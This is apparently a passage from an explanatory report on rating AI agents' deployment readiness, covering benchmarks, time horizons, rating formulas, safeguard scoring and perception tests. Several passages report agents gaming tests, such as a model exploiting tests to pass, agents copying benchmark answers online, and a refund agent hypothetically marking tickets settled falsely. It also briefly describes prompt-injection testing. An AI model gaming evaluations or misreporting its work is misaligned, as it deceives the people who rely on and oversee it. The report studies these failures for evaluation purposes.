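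Clustering, by contrast, increases the number of tests needed because it makes each additional test less informative. If assessors run 30 tasks ten times each, they have 300 results but only 30 different tasks. Even with no failures, this supports a success rate of about 90% on new tasks, not 99%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore treat repeated runs of a task as a single case. They also group cases from the same customer or site in the calculation.

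Attackers undermine the assumption most seriously. Once a fraudster finds wording that gets the refund agent to pay, the same wording will probably work again, and other fraudsters may copy it. The shop learns almost nothing about this risk from a thousand honest requests, so it has to hire people to try to cheat the agent.

### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how AI agents' success rates change with task length. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks and has agents attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. The curve usually slopes downwards because agents fail more often on longer tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. If the horizon is two hours, the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent may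 take much more or less time than that.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

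A 50% success rate is far too low for most uses, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is considerably shorter. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles. If the odds halve with each doubling, they fall from 4 to 1 (80% success) to 1 to 1 (50% success) over two doublings, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes.

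The slope in this example is invented, and a curve fitted mainly to tasks of medium difficulty may be wrong near 99%. Still, anyone who takes "16 hours" as the length of job they can safely give an agent will be badly mistaken.

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The model sometimes got a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Under different scoring methods, its 50% horizon came out at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust, and the two higher ones are far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

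Suppose a company wants an agent for projects that take an employee a 40-hour week, and will start a pilot if the agent is likely to complete at least half of them. The company would start the pilot based on either of the two higher figures but not the lowest, though all three describe the same attempts by the model. For a readiness rating, cheating should count as failure. The company needs the project done, and a refund agent that marks tickets as settled without settling them has failed, even if its statistics look good. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating would also be too lenient, because it assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest.

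METR appears not to have published time horizons for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 by early October 2026. In any case, a time horizon can support level 5 at most because it summarizes benchmark results.

### Flawed tests, shortcuts and harnesses

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, with automated tests that check whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems (27.6% of the total) that models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

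The audited problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the whole benchmark (59.4% of 27.6%). Faulty tests lower scores and memorised problems raise them, and nobody can tell from a score how far these errors cancel out. A threshold of 99% makes no sense on such a test, because an agent that repaired every fault correctly might well miss it, and one that passed would probably have memorised answers. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

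Tests can also be too easy to pass. Mehta cites an analysis in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks.

Evaluators usually find such problems by reading logs of what agents did. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which runs agents on nine benchmarks through a common testing system and keeps complete logs. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models, at a cost of about $40,000, and used AI models to help search the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and copied the answer. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a serious error with a real customer. Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that test data had leaked into one harness, and they excluded its results.

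In a readiness assessment, logs like these are at least as useful as the score. An agent that charges the wrong card in 2% of bookings and one that gives up on 2% may both score 98%, but only the second is close to being ready for a pilot.

The harness can change a score as much as the model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

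Both figures are genuine. The standard harness is better for comparing models because every model gets the same support, but the higher figure is more relevant to a buyer who will use OpenAI's features. A buyer with a different harness can't assume that either figure will apply. If the pass mark were 99%, one combination of model and harness would pass and the other would fail by a wide margin.

Published comparisons often can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Kapoor and colleagues report that before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks it covers had results for at least four of HAL's models with the same harness. HAL's data have since grown to 29,923 attempts with 54 models and 13 harnesses, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations are still missing because agent tests are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers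 replace a model without notice and keep the same name. So a score from last month may belong to a model that customers can no longer use.

### What predicts readiness better than accuracy?

Accuracy, the share of tasks completed correctly, leaves out much of what a business cares about. Mehta proposes a broader score called CLEAR, which combines cost, latency (how long the agent takes), efficacy (mainly accuracy), assurance (security and compliance with company policy) and reliability over repeated attempts. By default, all five count equally.

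Mehta tested CLEAR on six agents and 300 business tasks. The agents' accuracy was similar, from 68.7% to 74.1%, but their cost per task ranged from $0.27 to $5.12. The most accurate agent was also the most expensive. Mehta then asked 15 people who lead AI deployments at companies to judge results on 40 tasks each and rate the agents' readiness on a five-point scale. Accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.41 with their ratings (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). Accuracy and cost together reached 0.58, and the full CLEAR score reached 0.83. The experts gave the most weight to reliability.

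The paper's summary overstates this result by describing it as predicting "production success". The study compared CLEAR with experts' opinions about readiness, but didn't check those opinions against how the agents later performed in production. It is good evidence that experienced people consider more than accuracy, but it can't show whether the other factors they consider predict success in production.

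One of the paper's reliability figures also looks wrong. The agent that did best on reliability reportedly completed 70.3% of tasks on a single attempt and 72.8% on eight attempts in a row. This is impossible on the same set of tasks, since an agent can't succeed eight times in a row without succeeding the first time. Mehta measured reliability on a sample of 60 tasks, which may have been easier than the full 300. But the paper also calls the 72.8% a drop from the single-attempt figure, although it is higher.

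Chatrath and colleagues take a different approach and rate the agent together with the people who check its work. In the simplest version, the agent states how confident it is in each result. The business accepts results above some level of confidence and sends the rest to an employee. If *c* is the share of results accepted without review, *a* is the agent's success rate on those, and *h* is the success rate on reviewed cases, then the reliability of the whole arrangement is

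*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Suppose the refund agent settles 70% of requests alone and gets 98% of them right, while employees get 99.5% of the others right. Overall reliability is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.995, or 98.45%. If the target is 99%, the shop has to raise the confidence level it requires for the agent to act alone and pay for more employee reviews. It chooses that level using one set of cases, then tests it unchanged on new ones, because a level tuned to particular cases will look better on them than it really is.

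Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%, a negligible difference. To reach a target of 76%, however, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. A benchmark that recorded only accuracy would have ranked GPT-5.4 slightly higher, even though it needs more human review to reach the target.

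A target of 76% is low for medical work. The result also depends on an assumed reviewer accuracy, because the test used past records with no live review. The method therefore calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the arrangement would still qualify, and a hospital could check whether its own staff do better. Of the approaches described here, this one comes closest to what a readiness rating needs, because it ties the result to a stated task and amount of supervision.

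Agents already in use are another source of evidence. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build them, covering 86 systems in production or pilots, and interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six running pilots. Most of these agents were tightly restricted, with 68% taking at most ten steps before a person intervened. Such a limit makes sense because even an agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete only about 90% of ten-step tasks. Several teams also released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and supervision is easier.

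Pan and colleagues report that 75% of the teams used no formal benchmark and instead compared versions in use or asked experts for feedback, and that 74% of the agents depended mainly on people to check their work. Suitable benchmarks were scarce and hard to create. A better benchmark score for the model also did not guarantee a better agent. Interviewees described newer models that broke an existing agent, and one team had to keep old models running alongside new ones as a result.

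These figures come from volunteers who took part between April and November 2025, many of them in the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study also concentrated on agents that had reached a pilot or production. Teams whose agents failed may have limited them to ten steps and checked their work just as carefully, so developers can't tell from the survey which of these habits helped agents reach that stage.

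## How is a readiness rating worked out, step by step?

After gathering the evidence, an assessor has to turn it into a single level, ideally the same one that another assessor would choose. No official guide appears to set out a procedure for agents, so the steps below combine rules from several published schemes, mainly the unified scale that Vasquez and colleagues introduced in August 2026.

1. Fix the unit of assessment, meaning the exact version and set-up of the agent.
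2. Write the claim: the task, the conditions, the human involvement and the required reliability.
3. Place the evidence on the nine levels according to the environment it comes from.
4. Apply a cap (an upper limit) for each known deficiency.
5. Take the minimum of the evidence level and the caps.
6. If two levels still seem possible, choose the lower one.
7. Record what would raise or lower the rating.

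Suppose the refund agent has finished the live trial described earlier, and its final version has passed the acceptance tests for every kind of refund request at its own shop.

### The unit and the claim

Besides the model, the harness and the tools, Hsu and colleagues record the credentials, the hosting, the accountable owner and the date when all this applied. Credentials matter because an agent with read-only access to a test system poses a different risk from the same agent with access to live payments. If the agent can hand work to a second agent, the record must also state what the second agent may do on the first agent's behalf. Otherwise, a refund agent that isn't allowed to send money could ask a payments agent to send it.

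The claim for the refund agent might read: "Version 3.2 settles all refund requests of up to £500 at this shop without approval, passes larger ones to an employee, and decides at least 99% of cases correctly." An assessor can test each part of that sentence, and the 99% threshold determines how many test cases they need.

Hsu and colleagues also want the claim to name prohibited actions as well as permitted ones. They sort actions into twelve classes, ordered roughly by how hard the actions are to undo. The classes range from reading records, through writing notes and contacting customers, to moving funds, changing access rights and creating further agents. The refund agent's claim would list moving funds as permitted and changing access rights as prohibited. If the agent's login lets it change access rights, the claim is false, even if the agent has never done so.

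The scale for human involvement has five tiers, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. The tier depends on what people actually do. If employees approve every payment by reflex, the agent belongs in the next tier up, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure. A company could check this by planting harmless wrong proposals in the queue, stopping them before they take effect, and counting how many the employees catch. If they catch only 6 out of 20, the agent is effectively running with very little supervision, and the company should revise its claim to match.

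### Placing the evidence

The unified scale combines the European version of the nine levels, the machine learning levels of Lavin and colleagues, and the six dimensions of Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues. An assessor starts with the most advanced environment where somebody has shown the system working. Vasquez and colleagues prefer this starting point to test scores, partly because an assessor can usually identify the environment from a written description.

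At level 1, nobody has run an experiment. Level 2 requires exploratory tests on sample or synthetic data. Level 3 requires a benchmark or testbed with defined measures, and level 4 requires components that work together in a controlled setting. A system reaches level 5 when its developers have validated it on real, representative data. At level 6, it works as part of a larger workflow in front of people outside the research team, and the team has drafted product requirements. At level 7, it is a prototype in the real setting, and at level 8, it is a complete system that has met all its requirements.

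Level 9 requires sustained use, monitoring for changes in data and performance, and a process for acting on the results. A launched system without monitoring stays at level 8, no matter how many customers it has.

A beta release, in which a company lets customers use an unfinished product, counts as level 7. It ranks above the simulations of level 6 because it has real users and real data, but below level 8 because nobody has yet verified the finished product against all its requirements. The assessor has to ask which tests the current version has passed rather than rely on the label, because a company might keep the word "beta" on a finished product to lower expectations, or drop it from an unfinished one to win customers. Vasquez and colleagues point out that a publicly reachable model is not a pilot unless real users are involved, so putting a model online is not enough to reach level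 7.

They also accept a shadow deployment, where the system processes live data but its decisions have no effect, as evidence for level 7. This seems too generous for agents because shadow mode, like a test on recorded requests, can check single decisions but not how the agent handles a whole case.

Neither plans nor the record of a ready-made component counts towards a level on the unified scale. The model inside the refund agent may have served millions of people for a year, but the agent's level depends on its own record. The same is true of an agent built entirely from mature parts. Lavin and colleagues rate a system at the level of its least mature component, but this rule only sets an upper limit. Three level 9 components do not guarantee a level 9 system, because nobody has yet tested them together.

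Limits on an agent's behaviour are a partial exception. Some banks have platforms on which their staff build agents, and Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees are doing so at BNY, an American bank. If software on the platform blocks certain actions for every agent, a new agent doesn't need separate proof that it can't take them. But the block doesn't show that the agent's work is any good, and if one agent gets past it, it no longer counts as proof for any of the others.

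### Caps and the formula

Vasquez and colleagues avoid the problem of scales of different lengths by using each of the six dimensions (specification, algorithm, expert knowledge, and the existence, quality and legality of the data) to set a cap on the system's level. An assessor sets the cap at 9 (no restriction) unless there is explicit evidence of a deficiency, which lowers it to 6, or to 4 if the deficiency is more severe. For example, if the developers have not established that they may legally use their data, the system can't rise above level 4.

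The formula for the final level *L* is

*L* = min(*e*, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₅, *c*₆, *r*)

Here *e* is the level the evidence supports, *c*₁ to *c*₆ are the six caps, and *r* is a regulatory limit, which is 7 for an uncertified system in a regulated field and 9 otherwise.

Suppose a regulator must certify any software that pays out customers' money without approval, and has not yet certified the refund agent. Suppose also that the shop's own test report lists a gap in data quality, because nobody has checked the old decisions on gift purchases that serve as the answer key. We assume here that this gap caps the rating at 6. That cap is debatable, because Vasquez and colleagues leave the criteria that separate a 6 from a 4 to the instructions for their rating software, and all the caps in their examples are 4s.

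The evidence supports level 8, so the rating is min(8, 9, 9, 6, 9, 9, 9, 7) = 6. It could then rise as follows:

| Stage | Evidence | Lowest cap | Regulatory limit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Employees check the old decisions, and the agent still passes its tests | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| The regulator certifies the agent | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| The agent has been in sustained use, with monitoring that works | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

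The rating rises only when the lowest number rises. If the regulator certified the agent before anyone checked the old decisions, the rating would stay at 6.

How the shop closes the gap also matters. If employees only correct the answer key, the agent stays the same and its evidence still counts. If the corrected key shows that the agent handles gifts badly and the developers rewrite its prompt, they have reworked a component, so the system has to go back and repeat its tests.

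A capped rating can mislead on its own. The refund agent is rated 6 today, but it has done far more than run as a prototype in a simulated setting, which is what level 6 normally describes. A legal problem would cap it at 4, the same rating as an agent that has only run on a developer's computer. The assessor should therefore write something like "TRL 6, limited by data quality, with evidence at 8".

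The regulatory limit causes trouble where no suitable certificate exists. US banking regulators issued guidance in April 2026 that, according to Hsu and colleagues, leaves agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management, the established process for checking the models banks rely on. An agent in a regulated field without a certificate would stay at level 7 indefinitely, even after years of good service. The assessor should state next to the rating that it reflects the regulator's position more than the agent's readiness.

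### What to do about missing information

If a description doesn't mention one of the six dimensions, Vasquez and colleagues treat the omission as neutral and leave the cap at 9. They designed the scale for assessors who have only a written description, and a missing sentence about data quality doesn't prove the data are bad.

This makes sense for research reports but is risky for buyers. Under the formula, a seller who admits that nobody checked the old gift decisions gets a 6, while a seller who has the same problem but doesn't mention it gets a 7. Buyers can ask the seller the six questions directly and count a refusal to answer as a deficiency.

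Vasquez and colleagues also wrote software, called RAIL, that applies the scale with eight AI "experts". One places the evidence, and six each look for deficiencies in a single dimension without seeing the others' findings. Ordinary code then takes the minimum, and the last expert reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it. A human panel could divide the work in the same way. Someone impressed by a year of excellent refund decisions may be tempted to overlook a legal problem, but that is harder if a colleague has already recorded it and nobody may raise the result.

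If a dimension expert returns an unreadable answer, the software records no cap, so a technical fault can hide a real deficiency. Copying this behavior would be a mistake, and asking the expert again would be safer.

### Wider claims and doubtful cases

The same evidence supports a lower rating if the claim is wider. For example, a salesperson might say the refund agent can settle refunds for any online shop. The unified scale rates a system at the generality claimed for it, so a year of work at one shop no longer counts for much. For other shops, the developers have only the disputed test on a partial copy of another order system. The evidence supports level 5 if that copy was realistic enough, and level 4 if it wasn't.

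Under the rule for doubtful cases, the evidence level is 4, and min(4, 6, 7) = 4. Neither better data nor a certificate would raise this rating, because the missing evidence has to come from other shops. If the salesperson says the agent can do any customer-service task, the rating falls to 1, because only a design note supports that claim and the unified scale requires exploratory experiments for level 2. (The earlier chart put this step at 2 because the standard definition of that level requires only a formulated concept.)

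Narrowing the claim can raise the rating. If the shop excludes gift purchases from the claim, the unchecked gift decisions no longer matter, so the data-quality cap no longer applies and the rating rises from 6 to 7 without further work on the data. This is legitimate only if the agent recognises gift purchases and passes them to an employee. The assessor has to test this too, because customers don't always mention that something was a gift.

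Choosing the lower level in doubtful cases makes ratings too low on average. The shop may then pay for an unnecessary test, but if the agent is rated too high, the shop may send real money to the wrong people. An assessor can preserve more information by writing "4, or 5 if the test copy was realistic", which also tells the developers what to find out next.

### What would change the rating

The last step is to write down when the rating stops being valid. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that cancel a claim, changes that require a partial retest, and changes that have no effect. A claim normally lapses if the model or harness changes significantly, if the agent gets a new field of use, a more consequential type of action or new routes for delegating work, or if it loses an important control.

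A record for the refund agent might contain these entries:

- Rating: TRL 6 for refunds of up to £500 at one shop, without approval.
- Reason: data quality limits the rating to 6. The evidence is at 8, and there is no certificate.
- To reach 7: check the old decisions on gifts and repeat the tests.
- Changes that cancel the rating: a new model, a higher payment limit, a second shop, or the removal of the emergency stop.
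- Review date: twelve months from now, if nothing has changed before then.

The record should include the evidence level because the rating alone may not show a setback. Under the switchback rule, a new model would reduce the evidence level from 8 to 7 at most. The formula would still give a rating of 6, so anyone who looked only at the rating would not notice that the agent had to repeat its tests.

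### Permissions, stopping and side effects

The six dimensions are better suited to systems that make predictions than to systems that act. A refund agent that only drafts decisions and one that pays out money unsupervised would receive the same six caps, because none of the dimensions covers what an agent may do, how people can stop it, or what else it might change while doing its job.

AgentStripes, which Naik and colleagues published in October 2026, fills much of this gap with 40 capabilities in 12 areas. Assessors check whether the agent has only the access its task requires and whether actions with real effects need approval or have firm limits. They check whether every run has a limit on steps, time or spending, and whether a person can halt the agent quickly. They also look for ways to undo actions and for a check that an action worked before the agent reports success. Without such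 a check, the agent might tell a customer that money is on its way when the payment has timed out.

Each capability is rated 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong). A rule that exists only in the agent's prompt scores at most 1. An instruction never to refund more than £500 would therefore rate lower than a payment tool that rejects larger amounts. This seems right, because the tool would still enforce the limit if a customer persuaded the model to ignore the instruction, as may happen.

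Naik and colleagues score the strength of the evidence separately, as a credit from 0 to 1. Documentation gets 0.50, code usually 0.70, the developer's own recorded runs 0.85, a published test suite that anyone can repeat 0.95, and tests by the assessor or an independent party 1.00. To find a capability's contribution, they divide its rating by 3 and multiply the result by this credit. If the payment limit is rated strong (3) but assessors have only seen it in the code, it contributes 3/3 × 0.70 = 0.70.

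Under this arithmetic, a strong mechanism that appears only in the documentation contributes 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that assessors have found in the code (2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47). Naik and colleagues recognise this problem and report the ratings and the evidence separately alongside the score.

The contributions go into a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100, in which capabilities count for more if their absence could do more harm. Every 12.5 points earn a stripe, up to seven. A set of conditions, called gates, then limits the result:

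| What assessors find | Most stripes possible |
|---|---|
| Something basic is missing, such as a description of what the agent is for | 0 |
| An important safeguard is less than adequate | 1 |
| The safeguards are adequate, but assessors have seen them only in documents or code | 2 |
| The developer's recorded runs show the safeguards working | 4 |
| A repeatable public test suite or the assessor's own tests show them working | 6 |
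| Someone independent of both developer and assessor has tested them | 7 |

Suppose the refund agent scores 55 points, which is worth four stripes. If assessors have seen its safeguards only in the code, it gets two. If its payment limit exists only in the prompt, it gets one.

The higher levels require running the agent because a safeguard that appears in the code may not be active. In one of Naik and colleagues' examples, the code includes an approval step, but a setting switches it off in production. A safeguard counts only if the agent passes every scenario at least five times without a failure. To show that it ignores instructions hidden in messages or documents, such as an email telling it to refund an order in full, the agent must withstand at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen.

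Twenty attacks are still a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random from all attacks, resisting all twenty would show only that the agent resists at least about 86% of attacks, at 95% confidence.

AgentStripes also treats missing information more cautiously than the unified scale does. If assessors can't check an important safeguard, they report a range, such as one to two stripes, and use the lower figure as the headline rating. This rule is better for buyers because sellers gain nothing by withholding information.

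The scheme is weaker on permissions than its list of capabilities suggests. In the version Naik and colleagues tested, nine capabilities count only when they raise the score, and one of these is limiting an agent to the access it needs. A refund agent that could delete the shop's order database would therefore lose no points for having that access. The next version counts this capability normally. So far, the thresholds and weights rest on the developers' own judgement, and Naik and colleagues say nobody should use a level to decide whether to accept an agent for deployment.

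AgentStripes can't replace a readiness level because it rates how well developers have built an agent, not how far they have tested it in a particular job. But an assessor could borrow its main idea and add a rule to the formula that caps an agent at 6 until someone has seen its payment limit, approval step and emergency stop work in a run. Mistakes start to cost real money at level 7, so it seems reasonable to require this proof first. The cap is a suggestion, and no published scheme appears to have included it.

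### Grading a product task by task

MLCommons (2025) asked experts which evaluations they would need if they had to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. In December 2025, members of the consortium proposed a set of levels for such decisions in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), which grades an agent separately for each task. The examples in the last column are invented.

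| Level | What the agent must show | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0: research grade | It may be able to do the task | Scores well on a research benchmark for shop returns |
| R1: capable | It does the task correctly in usual circumstances | Decides ordinary requests correctly |
| R2: bounded | It stays within its task | Declines to book a customer's holiday |
| R3: confidential, controlled and robust | It protects private data, leaves people in control and copes with unusual situations | Reveals nothing about other customers' orders, asks before it takes irreversible steps and handles a payment outage |
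| R4: secure | It withstands attacks and misuse | Pays nothing to fraudsters who try to trick it |
| R5: reliable | It is predictable and can explain its actions | Treats similar requests alike and gives the real reason for a refusal |

The fictional product CarLogic negotiates car sales. It is capable, bounded and controlled at this, but it sometimes reveals the lowest price a dealer would accept. It scores badly at ordering stock for a small grocery shop because its developers trained it to refuse work other than car sales. That same refusal earns it the "bounded" level for car sales. A single rating for CarLogic would hide either its success at selling cars or its failure at ordering stock.

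Thorough tests for thousands of tasks would be very expensive, so the plan is to build tests for each level only once some agent has reached the level below. In December 2025, McGregor and colleagues found that agents were not yet good enough at airline bookings, shop orders or telephone support to justify building the R1 tests. They thought agents might be good enough at running a simulated vending machine business. On the first three tasks, an agent was counted as successful only if it succeeded four times in a row. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these findings describe the agents of 2025. Nobody had yet built tests for any level above R0, so the ladder is still mostly a plan for rating agents.

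The plan uses research benchmarks to rule out agents that are not worth testing further. McGregor and colleagues argue that a poor score on such a benchmark safely shows that agents can't do a task, even though a good score doesn't prove that they can. But faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, which suggests that a poor score can be misleading too. A capable agent might never reach R1 if it is tested on a benchmark like that.

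The order of the levels is also debatable. McGregor and colleagues put security at R4 because agents that lack the earlier qualities are rarely secure. That order may be efficient for building tests, but it is poor for launching a refund agent, which could encounter a fraudster on its first day. A shop should therefore test for attacks before it starts a public pilot, whatever level the agent has reached.

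McGregor and colleagues propose keeping some of the tasks secret when testing agents sold as general-purpose. If developers know only that the tests concern customer service, and not that they involve shops and airlines, a good result is better evidence that the agent could also handle hotel bookings or plumbers' appointments. Secret tasks could help test broad claims such as "any customer-service task", which no evidence supports for the refund agent.

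The R levels don't correspond to TRLs, because the R levels describe how well an agent behaves, not where people have tested it. A refund agent that has worked under close monitoring for a year might be at TRL 9 without having taken the security tests for R4. Another agent could pass every test up to R5 but have only benchmark results, which support TRL 5 at most. McGregor and colleagues treat the R levels as a way to shorten the list of candidates before buyers run their own acceptance tests.

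## How ready are agents that perceive?

To perceive, an agent must turn documents, speech, screens, images, video or sensor readings into a correct account of the situation it is acting in. The other three tiers depend on perception, because an agent that misunderstands its situation will do the wrong thing however skilfully it acts. The table rates three claims about perception, from narrow to broad. The ratings follow the method above and are working judgements, since nobody appears to have published levels for these exact claims.

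| Claim | TRL | What is missing for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Reads standard documents and ordinary speech in a known domain | 8 to 9 | A monitored record of use for each new product |
| Understands any software screen well enough to choose the next action | 5 to 7 | Published results from live use, with pass marks set in advance |
| Follows a live scene for hours and notices what matters | 3 to 4 | A prototype that catches most important events, first in recordings and then in a realistic live feed |

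### Recognition and perception

In a typical recognition test, a model sees a picture and picks a label from a fixed list. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) point out in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that models trained this way cannot go beyond their predefined labels. Suppose a customer sends the refund agent a photograph of a torn shoe. A recogniser that outputs "shoe, damaged" would get full marks on such a test. The agent also has to work out, without being told what to check, whether this is the shoe in order 4471, whether the tear looks like a fault or like wear, and whether anything in the picture contradicts the customer's message.

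Perception also continues after the agent acts. In *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta for designing agents, D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025) say an agent should track its progress and the overall context, which they call "situational evaluation". The refund agent, for example, has to read the page that appears after it presses "pay" and notice if the payment failed.

### Documents and speech

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated speech, text and facial recognition in 2022, with a separate set of steps for each.

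| Step | Speech | Text | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed voice commands: 9 | Characters on standard forms: 9 | Checking a cooperative person against one photograph: 9 |
| 2 | Large vocabulary in a restricted domain: 9 | Free-form handwritten characters: 9 (or 5 to 9) | Finding a person in a database, in good conditions: 9 |
| 3 | Free speech with noise and accents, in a restricted context: 3 to 7 | Free-form handwritten words: 5 to 9 (or 2 to 6) | Crowds, poor light and turned heads: 5 to 9 |
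| 4 | Native-speaker level in any context: 1 to 3 | Ancient or badly damaged texts: 2 to 6 (or "very low") | Equal accuracy across age, race and gender: 3 to 5 |
| 5 | None | None | Faces behind medical masks: 1 to 4 |

The report gives inconsistent values for text. The higher values come from its discussion, and those in brackets come from the chart caption, which appears to be off by one step. The discussion and caption match for standard forms.

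An agent that reads a shop's printed receipts and transcribes calls about its orders stays within the first two steps. Companies have sold products with voice commands since the 1980s, and text recognition has been in regular use since the 1990s, so level 9 seems a safe rating for the technology. That rating is based more on a long commercial record than on any test from 2026. The record doesn't carry over to a new agent built on a general-purpose model, which stays at level 8 at most until it has its own record.

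A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it reads an unusual kind of document. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a test of transcribing sheet music for string quartets, where 1 would be a perfect transcription. Astra scored 0.84 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.19, although Sol was close behind Astra on several other tests in the announcement. A shop whose suppliers send unusual invoices should test the agent on those invoices.

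An average rating for face recognition can also hide differences between groups of people. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite US government tests in which false match rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between racial groups. Speech recognition may similarly work less well for some accents. If the refund agent takes phone calls, it should be tested with callers whose accents match those of the shop's customers. Otherwise, its level 9 rating may apply to only some of them.

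### Unfamiliar software screens

Agents that use ordinary software look at the screen and click, as a person would. Developers often test how accurately they click with ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of more than 1,500 tasks on professional software. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), each task combines a screenshot with a short instruction, and a model succeeds if it clicks inside a box around the right target. The screenshots measure up to 5120 by 2880 pixels, so a button can be a tiny part of the image.

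Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) claimed the best result yet, 72.9%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In September, OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best model's error rate fell from about 27% to 7% in seven months, though both figures come from developers testing their own models.

Smaller models find some targets much less reliably than others. The 9-billion-parameter model in *Seg2Click* (2026) hit 94.1% of targets on everyday screens but 55.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Icons are harder to find than text. In *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026), one model found 84.4% of the text targets in software-development tools but 39.3% of the icons. A buyer whose staff use a program full of unlabelled icons should expect lower accuracy than the headline score.

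A target's position on the screen also affects how accurately models find it, though it shouldn't. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on icons placed at 1,600 positions on a range of backgrounds, with 48,000 trials per model. All five had "blind zones" where accuracy dropped sharply. Li and colleagues then shifted real ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots to move the same targets into or out of these zones. Moving a target in lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on average, and moving one out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't cross a boundary changed accuracy by less than a point.

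Blind zones covered 46% of the screen for the larger of two related models, against 8% for the smaller one. Uneven training data may be one cause, since Li and colleagues produced similar weaknesses by leaving out training examples from one part of the screen. They didn't test the strongest commercial models, so it's unclear whether those have the same problem. An assessor can easily check for blind zones by moving and resizing the window and running the same tasks again.

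Even a perfect ScreenSpot-Pro score would not establish the claim in the table, because each instruction specifies what to find. An agent issuing a refund must decide for itself whether "Void", "Reverse" or "Credit note" is the right button, and notice when a pop-up covers half the form. ScreenSpot-Pro tests one component, the ability to find a named target in a still image, and its results support level 5.

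The case for level 7 is that products already use agents to read real screens where mistakes have consequences. OpenAI, for example, offers Astra for filling in online forms and updating customer records. This would justify a 7 if someone had published how often agents misread those screens, measured against a stated requirement. Success on whole computer tasks belongs in the next tier because it mixes perception with action. Under the rule for doubtful cases, the rating is "5, or 7 if the developers' own records of live use are good enough".

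This is still a considerable advance. In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated models that learn from text, images, sound and other inputs at readiness levels 3 to 5, and described their abilities as early-stage.

### Live scenes that last for hours

A security camera or a pair of smart glasses produces continuous video with no natural point at which to ask a question. An agent watching it has to remember what happened an hour ago and decide when to speak. Many earlier tests didn't require this. *StreamArena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which a simple system that saw only the last four frames matched much more complex ones.

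Zhang and colleagues therefore used 243 full-length videos, averaging 88.8 minutes, with 3,646 open-ended tasks. In some tasks, a user tells the system in advance what to watch for, and it must raise the alert between half a second before the event and two seconds after it. People succeeded 91.5% of the time. The best system, StreamMind, which Zhang and colleagues built, succeeded 11.6% of the time. When the wait was longer than four minutes, people succeeded 83.4% of the time and StreamMind 7.5%.

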